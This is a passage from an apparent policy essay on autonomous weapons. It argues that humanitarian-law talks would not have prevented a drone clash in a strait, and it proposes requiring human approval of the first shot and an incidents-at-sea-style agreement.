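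The Geneva talks are not well suited to writing a rule on escalation either. They concern humanitarian law, which does not generally forbid one armed force to escalate against another. The ICRC lists "dangers of conflict escalation" among its concerns (ICRC, 2022), but its two bans would not have prevented the clash in the strait, where the drones, the ship and the shore battery were all military objectives by nature and no weapon was targeting people. A limit on the number of engagements, like the one in the September draft, would have done more, because the drones would have had to stop and wait for a person.

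Governments could start with a narrower rule that requires a person to approve the first shot at another country's forces in peacetime, with an exception for shooting down incoming missiles. Horowitz and Scharre have suggested an agreement on incidents involving autonomous systems, modelled on the 1972 deal in which the United States and the Soviet Union told their navies not to simulate attacks on each other's ships. Under such an agreement, country A could not have programmed its drone to aim a targeting radar at country B's drone as a show of resolve.
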